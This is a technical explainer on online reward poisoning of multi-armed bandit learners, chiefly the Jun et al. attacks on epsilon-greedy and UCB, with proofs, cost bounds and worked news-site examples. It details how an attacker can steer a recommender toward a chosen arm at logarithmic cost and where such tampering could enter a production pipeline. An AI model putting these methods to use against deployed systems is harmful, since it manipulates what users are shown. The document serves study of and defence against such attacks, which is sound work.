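# Online reward poisoning of UCB and epsilon-greedy bandits

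## What is a bandit learner, and what can the attacker see and change?

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options whose payoffs it does not know in advance, and it observes only the payoff of the option it chose. Websites use such algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements. In online reward poisoning, an attacker intercepts the payoffs and alters some of them before they reach the algorithm, to steer its later choices. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave the first such attack on two popular algorithms, epsilon-greedy and UCB ("upper confidence bound"), that works without knowledge of the true average payoffs. The attacker makes the algorithm choose an inferior option in almost every round, while the total change to the payoffs grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

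### The bandit problem

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as an example throughout. When a reader arrives, the site shows one article in its top slot, and the reader may click on it. Each article is an arm, and showing an article means pulling its arm. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. There are K arms and T rounds, and T is called the horizon.

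In a stochastic bandit problem, each arm i has a fixed reward distribution with mean μ_i, which the learner (the bandit algorithm) does not know. Each time the learner pulls an arm, the environment draws a reward from that arm's distribution, independently of the past. Suppose the site has three articles with click rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which are far higher than real click rates but keep the arithmetic simple. Showing a reader the third article does not reveal whether the same reader would have clicked on the first. The learner therefore has to spend some rounds exploring, or trying arms to find out how good they are, and it loses clicks when it tries a poor arm.

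Rewards need not be clicks. They may be revenue, or the measured effect of a treatment, and the theory asks only that they do not stray too wildly from their mean. The usual condition is that the noise is sub-Gaussian. LeanBandits' *Concentration inequalities*, part of a project to write bandit theory in a form that a computer can check, gives the standard definition. Applied to a reward X with mean μ, it requires for every real number λ that

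E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

The number σ is the noise level. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets the condition with equality, so a sub-Gaussian reward has tails about as thin as a normal one, or thinner. Any reward between 0 and 1, such as a click, meets the condition with σ = 1/2.

The standard measure of a learner's performance is regret: the expected reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. Write μ_best for the highest mean and N_i(T) for the number of times the learner has pulled arm i by round T. Then

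regret = Σ_i (μ_best − μ_i) · E[N_i(T)].

Each pull of an inferior arm adds that arm's shortfall to the total. If the site serves a million readers and shows the second article 10,000 times and the third 5,000 times, it loses 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 2,000 clicks out of the 300,000 it could expect from showing only the first article.

Results about regret describe how it grows with the horizon T. A quantity is O(log T) if, for large T, it stays below some constant multiple of the natural logarithm of T. This growth is very slow. When the horizon goes from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million, log T only doubles, from 9.2 to 18.4. A quantity is o(T) if its ratio to T shrinks to zero as T grows, so a learner that pulls an arm T − o(T) times pulls it in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no learner can do better than logarithmic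 regret. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) starts from this result and shows that simple learners reach this rate, with a bound that holds after any number of rounds and not only in the limit.

### Epsilon-greedy and UCB

For each arm i, both learners keep the empirical mean μ̂_i, the average of the rewards received from that arm so far. Both begin by pulling each arm once, then differ in how they choose which arm to pull.

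In round t, epsilon-greedy explores with probability ε_t, the exploration rate, by pulling an arm drawn uniformly at random from all K arms. Otherwise it exploits by pulling the arm with the highest empirical mean. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) calls this exploration "unguided" because it is as likely to pick an unpromising arm as a promising one.

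If ε_t is constant, this learner's regret grows in proportion to T, because it keeps choosing random arms in a fixed share of rounds. Auer and colleagues proved that decreasing ε_t as 1/t reduces regret to O(log T). The usual choice is ε_t = cK/t, capped at 1, for some constant c. This constant must be large when the arms are hard to tell apart. In their theorem it scales with 1/d², where d is a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms, and the learner must know d beforehand. For the three articles, d is 0.1, and ε_t = 1,800/t fits the theorem. The site then explores in all of its first 1,800 rounds, in about 13,200 of its first million, and in only about 8,300 of the next 99 million.

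Deployed systems do not always follow the theorem. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose stories for the MSN homepage with a form of epsilon-greedy and kept the exploration rate at 33%.

In an exploitation round, epsilon-greedy pulls an inferior arm only if that arm's average observed reward is at least as high as the best arm's. This requires either the inferior arm's average to be too high, or the best arm's to be too low, by at least half the gap between their true means. Exploration keeps adding data to both averages, so errors that large become rare. After that, nearly all pulls of inferior arms come from random exploration.

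UCB has no coin. In each round after the first K it computes an index for every arm and pulls the arm whose index is highest:

index of arm i = μ̂_i(t−1) + 3σ √( log t / N_i(t−1) ).

The first term is the arm's average reward, and the second is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more. An arm's index can be high because its average is high or because it has been pulled few times, and Slivkins notes that either is a good reason to try it.

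Jun and colleagues took the factor 3σ from a general family of UCB rules in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012). With sub-Gaussian noise, the chance that an arm's true mean lies more than x above the average of N rewards is at most exp(−Nx²/(2σ²)). Setting this bound to t^(−4.5) and solving for x gives x = 3σ√(log t / N), so the true mean is very unlikely to exceed the index. For clicks, with σ = 1/2, the bonus is 1.5√(log t / N), close to the √(2 log t / N) in the original UCB1 rule of Auer and colleagues.

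A short argument bounds how often UCB can pull a bad arm. Suppose that every average lies within its bonus of the true mean. The best arm's index is then at least μ_best, while the index of an inferior arm i is at most μ_i plus twice its bonus. UCB pulls arm i only if the second quantity reaches the first, so the bonus must still be at least half the arm's shortfall. Rearranged, this means that before any such pull

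N_i ≤ 36σ² log t / (μ_best − μ_i)².

Over a million readers, the bound is roughly 12,400 showings for the second article and 3,100 for the third, so at least 98% of readers see the first.

UCB never abandons an arm for good, though. While an arm goes unpulled, its pull count stays fixed and log t keeps growing, so its bonus grows until the learner tries it again. Epsilon-greedy also returns to every arm, but it does so at random, regardless of the arm's past rewards.

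### The attack protocol

Jun and colleagues place the attacker between the environment and the learner. Every round runs in the same order:

1. The learner picks an arm I_t by its usual rule, from the rewards it has received so far.
2. The environment draws the pre-attack reward r⁰_t from that arm's distribution.
3. The attacker sees both I_t and r⁰_t and chooses a perturbation α_t.
4. The learner receives the post-attack reward r_t = r⁰_t − α_t and updates the average of arm I_t with it.

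A positive α_t lowers the reward, a negative one raises it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The protocol doesn't limit the size of α_t. This is a poor fit for clicks, because a click recorded as −0.4 would reveal the attack, so bounded rewards need a different attack. The attacker acts after the learner chooses an arm, so it doesn't need to prepare changes for the other arms. Jun and colleagues contrast this with a concurrent model by Lykouris and colleagues, in which the attacker has to prepare its changes for all arms before the learner chooses.

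The learner does not account for the attacker. It chooses arms by its usual rule, using average rewards that now include the altered values.

The attacker knows which algorithm is running, the noise level σ, and every past pull and pre-attack reward. It also knows its own past perturbations, so it can compute the averages the learner is acting on. It does not need to know the exploration schedule of an epsilon-greedy learner, although the schedule affects how much the attacker must change the rewards in total. The problem is hard because the attacker does not know the true means μ_1, …, μ_K. If it did, it could calculate in advance how much to subtract from each arm's rewards. Instead, it has to estimate the amount from the noisy pre-attack rewards.

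The attacker wants the learner to pull one particular arm, the target arm. By convention it carries the label K. It can be any arm that is not the best, and the others come in no particular order. For every other arm i the gap

Δ_i = max(μ_i − μ_K, 0)

is the amount by which that arm truly beats the target. If the attacker wants the site to promote its third article, the gaps are 0.2 for the first article and 0.1 for the second. Bandit textbooks often use the same word and symbol for an arm's shortfall from the best arm, which is a different quantity: the first article has no shortfall at all, and it has the largest gap.

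The attack cost is the sum of the absolute perturbations, Σ|α_t|, over all T rounds. For example, lowering one reward by 0.5 and raising another by 0.2 costs 0.7. An attack is successful if the learner pulls the target arm T − o(T) times, in expectation or with high probability, and the cost is o(T). Without the cost condition, the task would be trivial because the attacker could inflate the target arm's reward in every round, at a cost proportional to T.

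Some learners cannot meet the condition that the target be pulled T − o(T) times. Perturbing rewards does not change what epsilon-greedy does when it explores. With three articles and a fixed exploration rate of 33%, exploration gives the two non-target articles a combined 22% of all rounds, so the target cannot reach T − o(T) pulls. The attacker can still make the learner choose the target in every exploitation round.

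### Where an attacker might stand

In the protocol, the reward goes from the environment to the learner in one step, but in a large web service it passes through several machines. Jun and colleagues give this as the motivation for their setting. They say an attacker could tamper with the reward when the system joins it to the arm that earned it, or when the system sends the joined record to the module that updates the learner.

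Both points exist in the system that Agarwal and colleagues built. When the MSN homepage chose a story, a client library logged the choice under a key. Readers' browsers reported clicks later and separately, through a web interface. A component called the Join Service waited ten minutes for a click with the matching key, then released the completed record to message queues that carried it to the learner. An attacker with write access to the Join Service or the queues would see the choice together with its reward, as the protocol requires. Being able only to send false clicks from a browser would give an attacker much less power than the protocol assumes.

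This describes an architecture, and neither paper reports that anyone has tampered with rewards in such a system. The plain bandit model also fits the MSN learner only loosely. The learner used each reader's location and past reading, which the plain model leaves out, and it received its rewards after a delay, with a new model going live every five minutes. Jun and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of harm, such as feeding a political group articles that reinforce or convert its opinions, or steering patients in a clinical trial toward one treatment.

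### How closely the attacker can know the means

The attacker sees the pre-attack rewards and can average them. To act on those averages it needs to know how far they may be from the truth, and it needs a guarantee that holds throughout the attack, since one bad estimate at the wrong moment could let another arm overtake the target. The confidence radius serves this purpose:

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log( π²Kn² / (3δ) ) ).

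Here n is the number of rewards in the average, and δ is the probability of failure the attacker will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's pre-attack average lies within β(n) of its true mean for all pull counts n at once.

The proof has two steps. The first is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of n independent rewards with noise level σ:

P( |average − μ| ≥ η ) ≤ 2 exp(−nη²/(2σ²)).

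The inequality follows from the sub-Gaussian condition because the noise in a sum of n such rewards is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ√n. Setting η = β(n) makes the exponent −log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) and the right-hand side 6δ/(π²Kn²), which bounds the probability that the guarantee fails for a given arm at a given n.

The second step uses the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum of 1/n² over all positive integers n is π²/6, so the failure probabilities add up to δ/K for each arm and to δ over all K arms. The factor π²Kn²/3 is inside the logarithm so that the failure probabilities of these infinitely many events sum to exactly δ.

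The bound has to cover every n because the number of times the learner pulls an arm is random and depends on the rewards. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that pulls an arm twice, pulls it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and never returns to it. Given that the final count is two, the rewards are no longer independent draws, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to their average. The standard fix is to treat each arm's rewards as if they were written in advance on a tape, with the j-th pull reading the j-th cell. For each fixed n, the average of the first n cells is then an average of n independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. A bound that holds for all n at once also holds for whichever n the learner reaches.

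The radius β(n) shrinks with every additional pull as long as δ is at most 1/2 and there are at least two arms. With σ = 0.1, two arms and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.31 after one pull, which is three times the noise level. It falls to 0.14 after 10 pulls and 0.053 after 100. Hoeffding's inequality alone would give 0.027 for a single arm and a count of 100 fixed in advance, so covering both arms and all counts roughly doubles the radius. Clicks are much noisier. With σ = 1/2 and three articles, β(1) is 1.6, too wide to rule out any click rate between 0 and 1. After 100 showings the radius is still 0.27, wider than any difference between the articles, and it takes about 10,000 showings to fall to 0.034.

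The attack does not weaken this guarantee, because altering rewards changes which arms the learner pulls and when, and so how far along each tape it gets, but not the pre-attack rewards on the tapes. The bound covers only the averages of these pre-attack rewards. The attacker can compute these averages for every arm, but the learner has no access to them for any arm whose rewards the attacker has altered.

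## Why can a small total change to rewards redirect the learner for good?

A learner with low regret mostly pulls the arm that looks best, and it estimates each arm's value only from the rewards it receives. If an attacker can make the target arm look best by altering only the other arms' rewards, the learner soon pulls those arms rarely, so the attacker seldom has to alter a reward. The argument is simplest for an attacker who knows the true means.

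### The oracle attack

Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone. Whenever the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker subtracts

α_t = max(μ_i − μ_K + ξ, 0).

Here ξ is a positive constant, the margin by which the attacker holds arm i below the target. An arm that is already worse than the target by ξ or more needs no change. On the news site, with a margin of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from every reward of the first article and 0.2 from every reward of the second. Their means fall from 0.30 and 0.20 to zero, while the target article stays at 0.10. (No real click could produce a reward of −0.3, so the example only shows the size of the costs.)

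Subtracting a fixed amount from an arm's rewards shifts their distribution without changing its shape. The rewards are still independent draws with noise level σ, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which arm K is the best arm. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) states the general principle that, because a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, running it under an attack that follows a preset rule is equivalent to running it in an environment that generates the altered rewards. The learner's regret guarantee then holds for the altered problem.

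The proof that the attack succeeds takes only a few lines. Suppose that the learner's regret on the altered problem is at most C log T for large T, where C does not depend on T. In that problem every pull of a non-target arm loses at least ξ compared with pulling the target. Therefore

ξ · Σ_{i≠K} E[N_i(T)] ≤ C log T,

and the expected number of non-target pulls is at most (C/ξ) log T. The target arm receives all the other pulls, which is T − O(log T). The attacker pays only for non-target pulls, so its expected cost is

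Σ_{i≠K} max(μ_i − μ_K + ξ, 0) · E[N_i(T)] = O( Σ_{i≠K} max(μ_i − μ_K + ξ, 0) · log T ).

This is Proposition 1 of Jun and colleagues. The proof uses nothing about the learner except its regret bound.

Each non-target article is now 0.1 worse than the target, so by the pull bound from the previous section, UCB shows each of them at most about 12,400 times over a million readers. The target gets at least 97% of the showings, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most about 6,200 in total. Over a hundred million readers, the limit on the total change rises by only a third, to about 8,300.

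The regret guarantee has to hold on the altered problem, which is a restriction for epsilon-greedy. Its schedule ε_t = 1,800/t assumes that the best arm leads by at least 0.1, so the guarantee would not apply if the attacker chose a margin of 0.02.

The total change can stay small because the learner is efficient. Ma and Zhou show this for learners that make no assumption about how rewards arise and whose regret over T rounds grows at most as T^α, for some α between 1/2 and 1. If the target arm's rewards always stay at least ρ above the lowest possible value, their attack changes rewards by at most M·T^α/ρ in total, for some constant M. This bound is smaller for learners with a better regret rate. They tested Exp3, a standard learner of this type, on a two-armed problem with a million rounds. The attack raised the target arm's share of pulls from 1.5% to 98.5% with a total change of about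 14,500. Under attack, a robust variant in its most cautious setting pulled the target in 63.2% of rounds, and the total change was about 368,000. In that setting, however, the variant no longer matches Exp3's regret guarantee.

The reduction to an altered problem also relies on each arm having its own mean, which the attacker can lower separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reduction can fail when actions share parameters, because the attacker may be unable to lower every other action's expected reward below the target's without changing the target's rewards.

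### How long the attacker must stay, and how large a margin to choose

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, explain that standard learners are vulnerable because they rely on a few early observations. Their clearest example is active arm elimination, a relative of UCB that permanently drops an arm once its average falls clearly behind. An attacker who corrupts the first O(log T) rounds can make this learner drop the best arm. The learner never tries that arm again, so the attacker can stop corrupting rewards.

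UCB and epsilon-greedy keep returning to every arm, so an attacker who wants to hold them to the target must keep perturbing rewards. Any learner that performs well on every problem must also keep returning, because the logarithmic lower bound on regret applies to each arm separately. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that such a learner must pull each inferior arm at least on the order of log T times. The attack makes the truly better arms look inferior, so the learner keeps trying them, and each pull would give it a genuine reward if the attacker were absent.

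The margin affects how often UCB makes these checks. A larger margin makes each perturbation larger, but UCB pulls an arm fewer times when its rewards are much lower than the target's. If the attacker raises the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 on the news site, the bound on how many times each non-target article is shown across a million readers falls from about 12,400 to 500. Each perturbation is more than twice as large, but the bound on the total change to rewards falls from 6,200 to about 650.

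Jun and colleagues work out the best margin when the attacker knows the horizon. Leaving out constants and the noise level, UCB pulls each non-target arm about 1 + (log T)/ξ² times, so an arm that beats the target costs the attacker

(Δ_i + ξ)(1 + (log T)/ξ²) = Δ_i + ξ + Δ_i (log T)/ξ² + (log T)/ξ.

For large T, the second and fourth terms matter most. They balance when ξ is about √(log T), making the total over all arms O(K√(log T)), which grows more slowly than log T. Achieving this requires the margin to grow with the horizon, which is possible only because the protocol sets no lower limit on rewards.

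### Why the attacker lowers other arms and does not raise the target

The attacker could also make the target, arm K, look best by adding max_i μ_i − μ_K + ξ to its reward each time the learner pulls it and leaving every other arm alone. The learner would again pull the target T − o(T) times. But the attacker would have to change the reward in every one of those rounds, so the total change would grow in proportion to T.

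On the news site with a margin of 0.1, an attacker who raised the target article's rewards would have to add 0.3 to each one. Over a million readers, UCB would show that article at least 984,000 times, so the total change would be at least 295,000. Lowering the other two articles' rewards instead takes a total change of at most about 6,200. Over a hundred million readers, the totals are roughly 30 million for raising the target's rewards and 8,300 for lowering the others.

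Boosting the target's rewards early would still require a large total change. If the attacker has added a total of B to the target's rewards over N pulls, the target's average is B/N higher than its genuine average. This gap shrinks as genuine rewards arrive. To keep the average up by a fixed amount, B must grow in proportion to N, and in a successful attack N is close to T. The same arithmetic applies to lowering another arm's average, but N then stays much smaller than T because the learner has mostly stopped choosing that arm.

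Research on arms that manipulate their own rewards, as a seller might, supports this. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that if an inferior arm knows nothing about the others, getting UCB to pull it more than order log T times takes a budget that grows at least in proportion to the number of pulls. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) finds that UCB and epsilon-greedy are robust to such arms. It contrasts this with unrestricted attacks, in which a budget of order log T can cause regret proportional to T.

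Fraudsters use both methods. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement and never click on it, so that its click rate looks low. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, describe Amazon sellers who refund buyers in exchange for five-star reviews.

Raising the target's rewards can make sense when rewards have a lowest possible value, because the attacker cannot push another arm below a target that already gives that value. In that case, Ma and Zhou raise the target's rewards by an amount that shrinks over time, for a total change of order T^((1+α)/2). For a learner whose regret grows as √T (α = 1/2), this is T^0.75, which is less than linear but far more than logarithmic. Zeng and colleagues prove that the attacks on UCB with the smallest total change must include some change to the target's rewards if rewards are bounded,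 the attacker can act only before deployment, and the target's mean is close to the lowest value.

### The constant attack

The oracle attack subtracts a different amount from each arm's rewards, depending on the true means. A cruder attack subtracts the same amount A from every non-target reward. Each non-target arm i then has mean μ_i − A, so the target is the best arm exactly when A is larger than μ_i − μ_K for every i. Jun and colleagues use this in Proposition 2 to show that, against a learner with logarithmic regret, the constant attack succeeds if and only if A > max_i Δ_i, and that a successful attack changes rewards by an expected total of O(A log T).

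The proof of success is the same as before, except that the margin is now the amount by which A exceeds the largest gap. If A is smaller than the largest gap, at least one other arm still beats the target after the subtraction. The learner's low regret then limits the target to O(log T) pulls, and the attacker subtracts A in almost every round. With A = 0.15 on the news site, the three articles have post-attack means of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. UCB keeps showing the first article to most readers, so the attack fails even though it changes rewards by a total of more than 142,000 over a million readers. If A equals the largest gap, the target ties with another arm, and low regret doesn't require the learner to favor either.

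A value of A far above the gaps is safe, but it can change rewards more than necessary. The excess is easy to calculate for epsilon-greedy, because almost all non-target pulls come from random exploration, which no perturbation can reduce. With the schedule ε_t = 1,800/t, exploration shows each non-target article about 4,400 times in the first million rounds. The total change to rewards is about 2,200 for the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1, about 2,600 for the constant attack with A = 0.3, and about 26,000 with A = 3. UCB pulls the non-target arms less often when A is larger, so a moderate excess can reduce the total change, as it does with the margin. Once UCB pulls each non-target arm only a few times, increasing A further only adds to the total.

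*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) refines the attack by giving each non-target arm its own constant C_i. The attack succeeds when every constant exceeds its arm's gap, and the total change to rewards is O(Σ_i C_i log T). An attacker who has only loose upper bounds on the gaps can therefore succeed, but may have to change rewards by much more than the oracle attack would.

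Jun and colleagues simulated the constant attack on epsilon-greedy and UCB for 10,000 rounds. They used two arms with normally distributed rewards, means of 1 and 0, and a standard deviation of 0.1. The target was the arm with mean 0. With A = 1.2, both learners pulled the target in nearly every round. A = 0.8 was smaller than the gap of 1 between the means, so it couldn't make the target the better arm. The total change to rewards grew logarithmically with the number of rounds when the attack lowered the better arm's rewards, and linearly when it raised the target's.

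We can use the pull bound for UCB to estimate the size of these differences. Subtracting A = 1.2 from each of the better arm's rewards makes that arm appear 0.2 worse than the target. UCB then pulls it at most about 83 times, so the changes total at most about 100. Adding 1.2 to each of the target's rewards instead would require a total change of at least 11,900. With A = 0.8, the better arm still leads by 0.2, so UCB pulls the target at most about 83 times, and the attacker's changes total more than 7,900.

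Both simulated values of A are well away from the gap. Proposition 2 describes what happens as the horizon grows, so a value of A barely above the gap may not work within 10,000 rounds. With A = 1.01, the target leads by only 0.01, and the bound on UCB's pulls of the other arm is about 33,000, more than the horizon.

### The attacker does not know the gaps

Without the true means, the attacker cannot calculate the oracle attack's subtractions or check that a constant subtraction is large enough. If the constant is below the largest gap, the attack fails and the total change to rewards grows linearly with the number of rounds. A cautious attacker would therefore guess high and risk changing rewards more than necessary. To do better, it must estimate the gaps from the pre-attack rewards.

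Waiting a long time to collect data before intervening increases the total change the attacker must make to the rewards. An undisturbed learner spends most of its time on the best arm and builds up a genuine average for it. Once the learner has recorded n genuine rewards for arm i, the attacker must subtract about n(Δ_i + ξ) in total to bring that average down to the desired level. Waiting also produces few observations of the target arm.

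If the attacker starts early, it makes its first perturbations using poor estimates. In the earlier two-arm example, where the confidence radius after one pull was 0.31, the estimated gap could be off by 0.62. Once the attack succeeds, the learner rarely pulls the other arms, so the attacker learns little more about them. Its estimate of the target's mean soon becomes very precise, but it still has to choose perturbations for the other arms.

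## How does the attack on epsilon-greedy work?

When epsilon-greedy exploits, it picks the arm with the highest average recorded reward. The attacker can compute these averages exactly, so it does not need to estimate the true mean reward of each non-target arm. In the attack of Jun and colleagues, when the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to put the arm's recorded average a safe distance below the target's. The attacker only has to allow for how far the target's average may still drift, and it soon has far more data on the target than on any other arm.

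### The rule

Suppose the learner pulls a non-target arm i in round t. The attacker chooses the smallest perturbation α_t ≥ 0 for which

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)).

Here μ̂_i(t) is arm i's average reward after the attack, including the reward from round t. N_K(t) is the number of times the learner has pulled the target so far, and β is the confidence radius defined earlier. The attacker never changes the target's rewards, so μ̂_K(t) is the average of the rewards the target actually produced. Jun and colleagues assume that the learner pulls the target first, so the attacker has a target average to compare against from the second round on. They note that the results also hold for any other starting order, but the notation is heavier.

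To find α_t, write the new average in terms of the old one:

μ̂_i(t) = [ N_i(t−1) μ̂_i(t−1) + r⁰_t − α_t ] / N_i(t).

Putting this into the rule and solving for α_t gives

α_t = max{ N_i(t−1) μ̂_i(t−1) + r⁰_t − N_i(t) [ μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)) ], 0 }.

The first two terms add up to what arm i's recorded rewards would total if the attacker did nothing this round. The third term is the largest total the rule allows. The attacker subtracts any excess.

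The formula uses the noise level σ, the number of arms, the attacker's chosen failure probability δ, and past rewards. It does not use the horizon or the exploration schedule, and the attacker does not need to know whether a pull came from exploration or exploitation.

### Two perturbations worked by hand

This example has two arms, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, the target's average stays at 0 and every reward from the other arm is exactly 1, so the gap is 1.

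The learner pulls the target once and then the other arm. The confidence radius after one target pull is β(1) = 0.312, so the rule requires the other arm's average to be at most −0.625. The attacker subtracts about 1.62 from the other arm's reward of 1, and the learner records −0.62.

The learner now exploits the target until that arm has 100 pulls, then pulls the other arm in a random exploration round. The radius has shrunk to β(100) = 0.053, so the other arm's average needs to be only 0.106 below zero, and its two recorded rewards must add up to at most −0.212. Without a perturbation they would add up to −0.625 + 1 = 0.375, so the attacker subtracts about 0.59.

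The second perturbation is smaller than the gap, even though the genuine reward was 1 above the target's average, because the first perturbation had pushed the arm's average lower than the rule now requires. The attacker can subtract that surplus from the second perturbation. The total after two pulls is 2.21, or 2 × 1.106, where 1.106 is the gap plus the current margin. If the third pull comes when the target has 1,000 pulls, the total rises to 3 × 1.039 and the third perturbation is 0.90. Later perturbations approach the gap, which is 1.

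The surplus lasts longer when the gap is smaller. If the other arm gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, the first perturbation would be 0.72. At the second pull, the rule would require a total of only 2 × 0.206 = 0.41, so the attacker would not change that reward.

Greater certainty adds little to the total perturbation, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 in the original example raises the first perturbation from 1.62 to 1.87, but it raises the total after two pulls by only 0.03.

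### Why every exploitation round goes to the target

The proof assumes that every arm's pre-attack average stays within its confidence radius at all times, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. It also takes δ ≤ 1/2, so that the radius shrinks with every pull. The claim is that at the end of every round from round K on,

μ̂_K(t) > μ̂_i(t) for every non-target arm i.

If this holds at the end of a round and the next round is an exploitation round, the learner must pull the target.

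Jun and colleagues prove the claim by induction. In the first K rounds the learner pulls the target and then each other arm once. The attacker places each of those arms at least 2β(1) below the target, so the claim holds at the end of round K.

Now suppose the claim holds at the end of round t − 1. If the learner pulls a non-target arm in round t, the attacker puts that arm's average at least 2β(N_K(t)) below the target's. The other averages don't change, so the claim still holds.

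The remaining case is a pull of the target. Its average may now fall, and the attacker does not touch it. Take any non-target arm i and let t′ be the last round in which the learner pulled it. Then

μ̂_K(t) > μ_K − β(N_K(t))
 > μ_K − β(N_K(t′))
 > μ̂_K(t′) − 2β(N_K(t′))
 ≥ μ̂_i(t′) = μ̂_i(t).

The first line uses the confidence guarantee in round t. The second follows because the target has more pulls now than in round t′, and so a smaller radius. The third uses the guarantee in round t′, when the target's average was at most β(N_K(t′)) above its true mean. The last line follows from the attacker's rule and the fact that arm i's average has not changed since t′. This completes the induction.

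The chain also shows why the margin is two radii. One radius allows for the target's average being too high when the attacker used it as a reference, and the other allows for it later falling too low. Suppose the target's true mean is 0 and its first reward is 0.25, which is inside β(1) = 0.31. With a margin of one radius, the attacker would leave the other arm's average at −0.06. If the target's second reward is −0.45, its average drops to −0.10, and the other arm then has the higher average. With two radii, the other arm's average is −0.37, while the confidence guarantee keeps the target's average above −0.25 from the second pull on.

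A reward of −0.45 would be 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is rare, but the guarantee has to cover it. The attack would still work with a narrower margin. The learner would pull the other arm in an exploitation round, and the attacker would then lower that arm's average again. The attacker would have to alter rewards on some extra non-target pulls, which the proof would no longer rule out.

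### What the attacker pays per pull

Single perturbations vary a good deal, as the worked example shows, but their sum has a simple form. The sum of an arm's recorded rewards equals the sum of its genuine rewards minus everything the attacker has subtracted. If the attacker perturbs arm i in round t, it does so by the smallest sufficient amount, so the arm's recorded average is exactly μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)). Writing μ̂⁰_i(t) for the arm's pre-attack average, the total subtracted from arm i up to that round is therefore

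N_i(t) [ μ̂⁰_i(t) − μ̂_K(t) + 2β(N_K(t)) ].

All the earlier perturbations have dropped out of the expression. With the confidence guarantee, μ̂⁰_i(t) is less than μ_i + β(N_i(t)) and μ̂_K(t) is more than μ_K − β(N_K(t)). The total is then less than

N_i(t) [ Δ_i + β(N_i(t)) + 3β(N_K(t)) ].

This is Lemma 3 of Jun and colleagues. On average, the attacker perturbs the reward from each pull of arm i by the gap plus an allowance for noise that shrinks as the data accumulate. Two of the target's three radii come from the margin, and one comes from the error in the target's average. If arm i's true mean is d below the target's, the attacker permanently stops perturbing that arm's rewards once β(N_i) + 3β(N_K) falls below d.

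The pull counts in this bound must be those of the last round in which the attacker perturbed arm i. Jun and colleagues state the bound for every round, which is slightly too strong; their proof covers only the rounds in which the attacker acts. In the worked example, the total perturbation is 1.62 after the attacker first acts. Just before the attacker acts again, when the target has 100 pulls, the formula gives only 1 + 0.312 + 3 × 0.053 = 1.47. This error does not affect how the total perturbation grows with the horizon, as the next part explains.

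### How often the attacker has to pay

After the first K rounds, the learner pulls a non-target arm only when it explores. The expected number of exploration pulls of arm i is the sum of ε_t/K over the rounds, and the attacker cannot change it. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with UCB, where adding observations of an arm reduces the learner's exploration of it.

The actual number of exploration pulls varies around its expectation, so the proof needs an upper limit that holds with high probability. Write S for the sum of the exploration rates ε_1 + … + ε_T. Jun and colleagues apply a concentration inequality for sums of independent random variables. It shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every non-target arm has fewer than M pulls and the target has more than M_K pulls, where

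M = S/K + √( 3 (S/K) log(K/δ) ),
M_K = T − S − √( 3 S log(K/δ) ).

(The calculation treats the first K rounds like any others. Counting the one compulsory pull of each arm separately would add at most 1 to M.)

Theorem 1 combines the pieces. If δ ≤ 1/2 and S is at least K log(K/δ)/(e − 2), then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learner pulls the target at least M_K times, and the attack cost is less than

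(Σ_i Δ_i) M + (K − 1) [ M β(M) + 3M β(M_K) ].

One δ covers the reward averages and the other covers the exploration counts. The condition on S keeps a parameter in the concentration inequality within its permitted range, and Jun and colleagues give a slightly looser version of M that holds for every horizon. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, also do without the condition. They consider an arm whose average stays below the highest one from some round on. If s is the sum of ε_t/K over the later rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner pulls that arm at most

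s + √( 2s log(1/δ) ) + (1/3) log(1/δ)

more times. This holds for any schedule that the learner fixes in advance.

Theorem 1 becomes easier to read for the usual schedule ε_t = cK/t. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most log T + 1, so S is at most cK(log T + 1) and M grows as log T. For the noise, the definition of the radius gives

M β(M) = σ √( 2M log( π²KM² / (3δ) ) ),

which grows as the square root of M, apart from a slowly growing logarithm of M. Once the target has at least M pulls, β(M_K) is no larger than β(M), and the whole noise allowance for one arm is at most 4M β(M). The result is Corollary 1, which puts the attack cost at order

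(Σ_i Δ_i) log T + σK √(log T),

up to factors of log log T.

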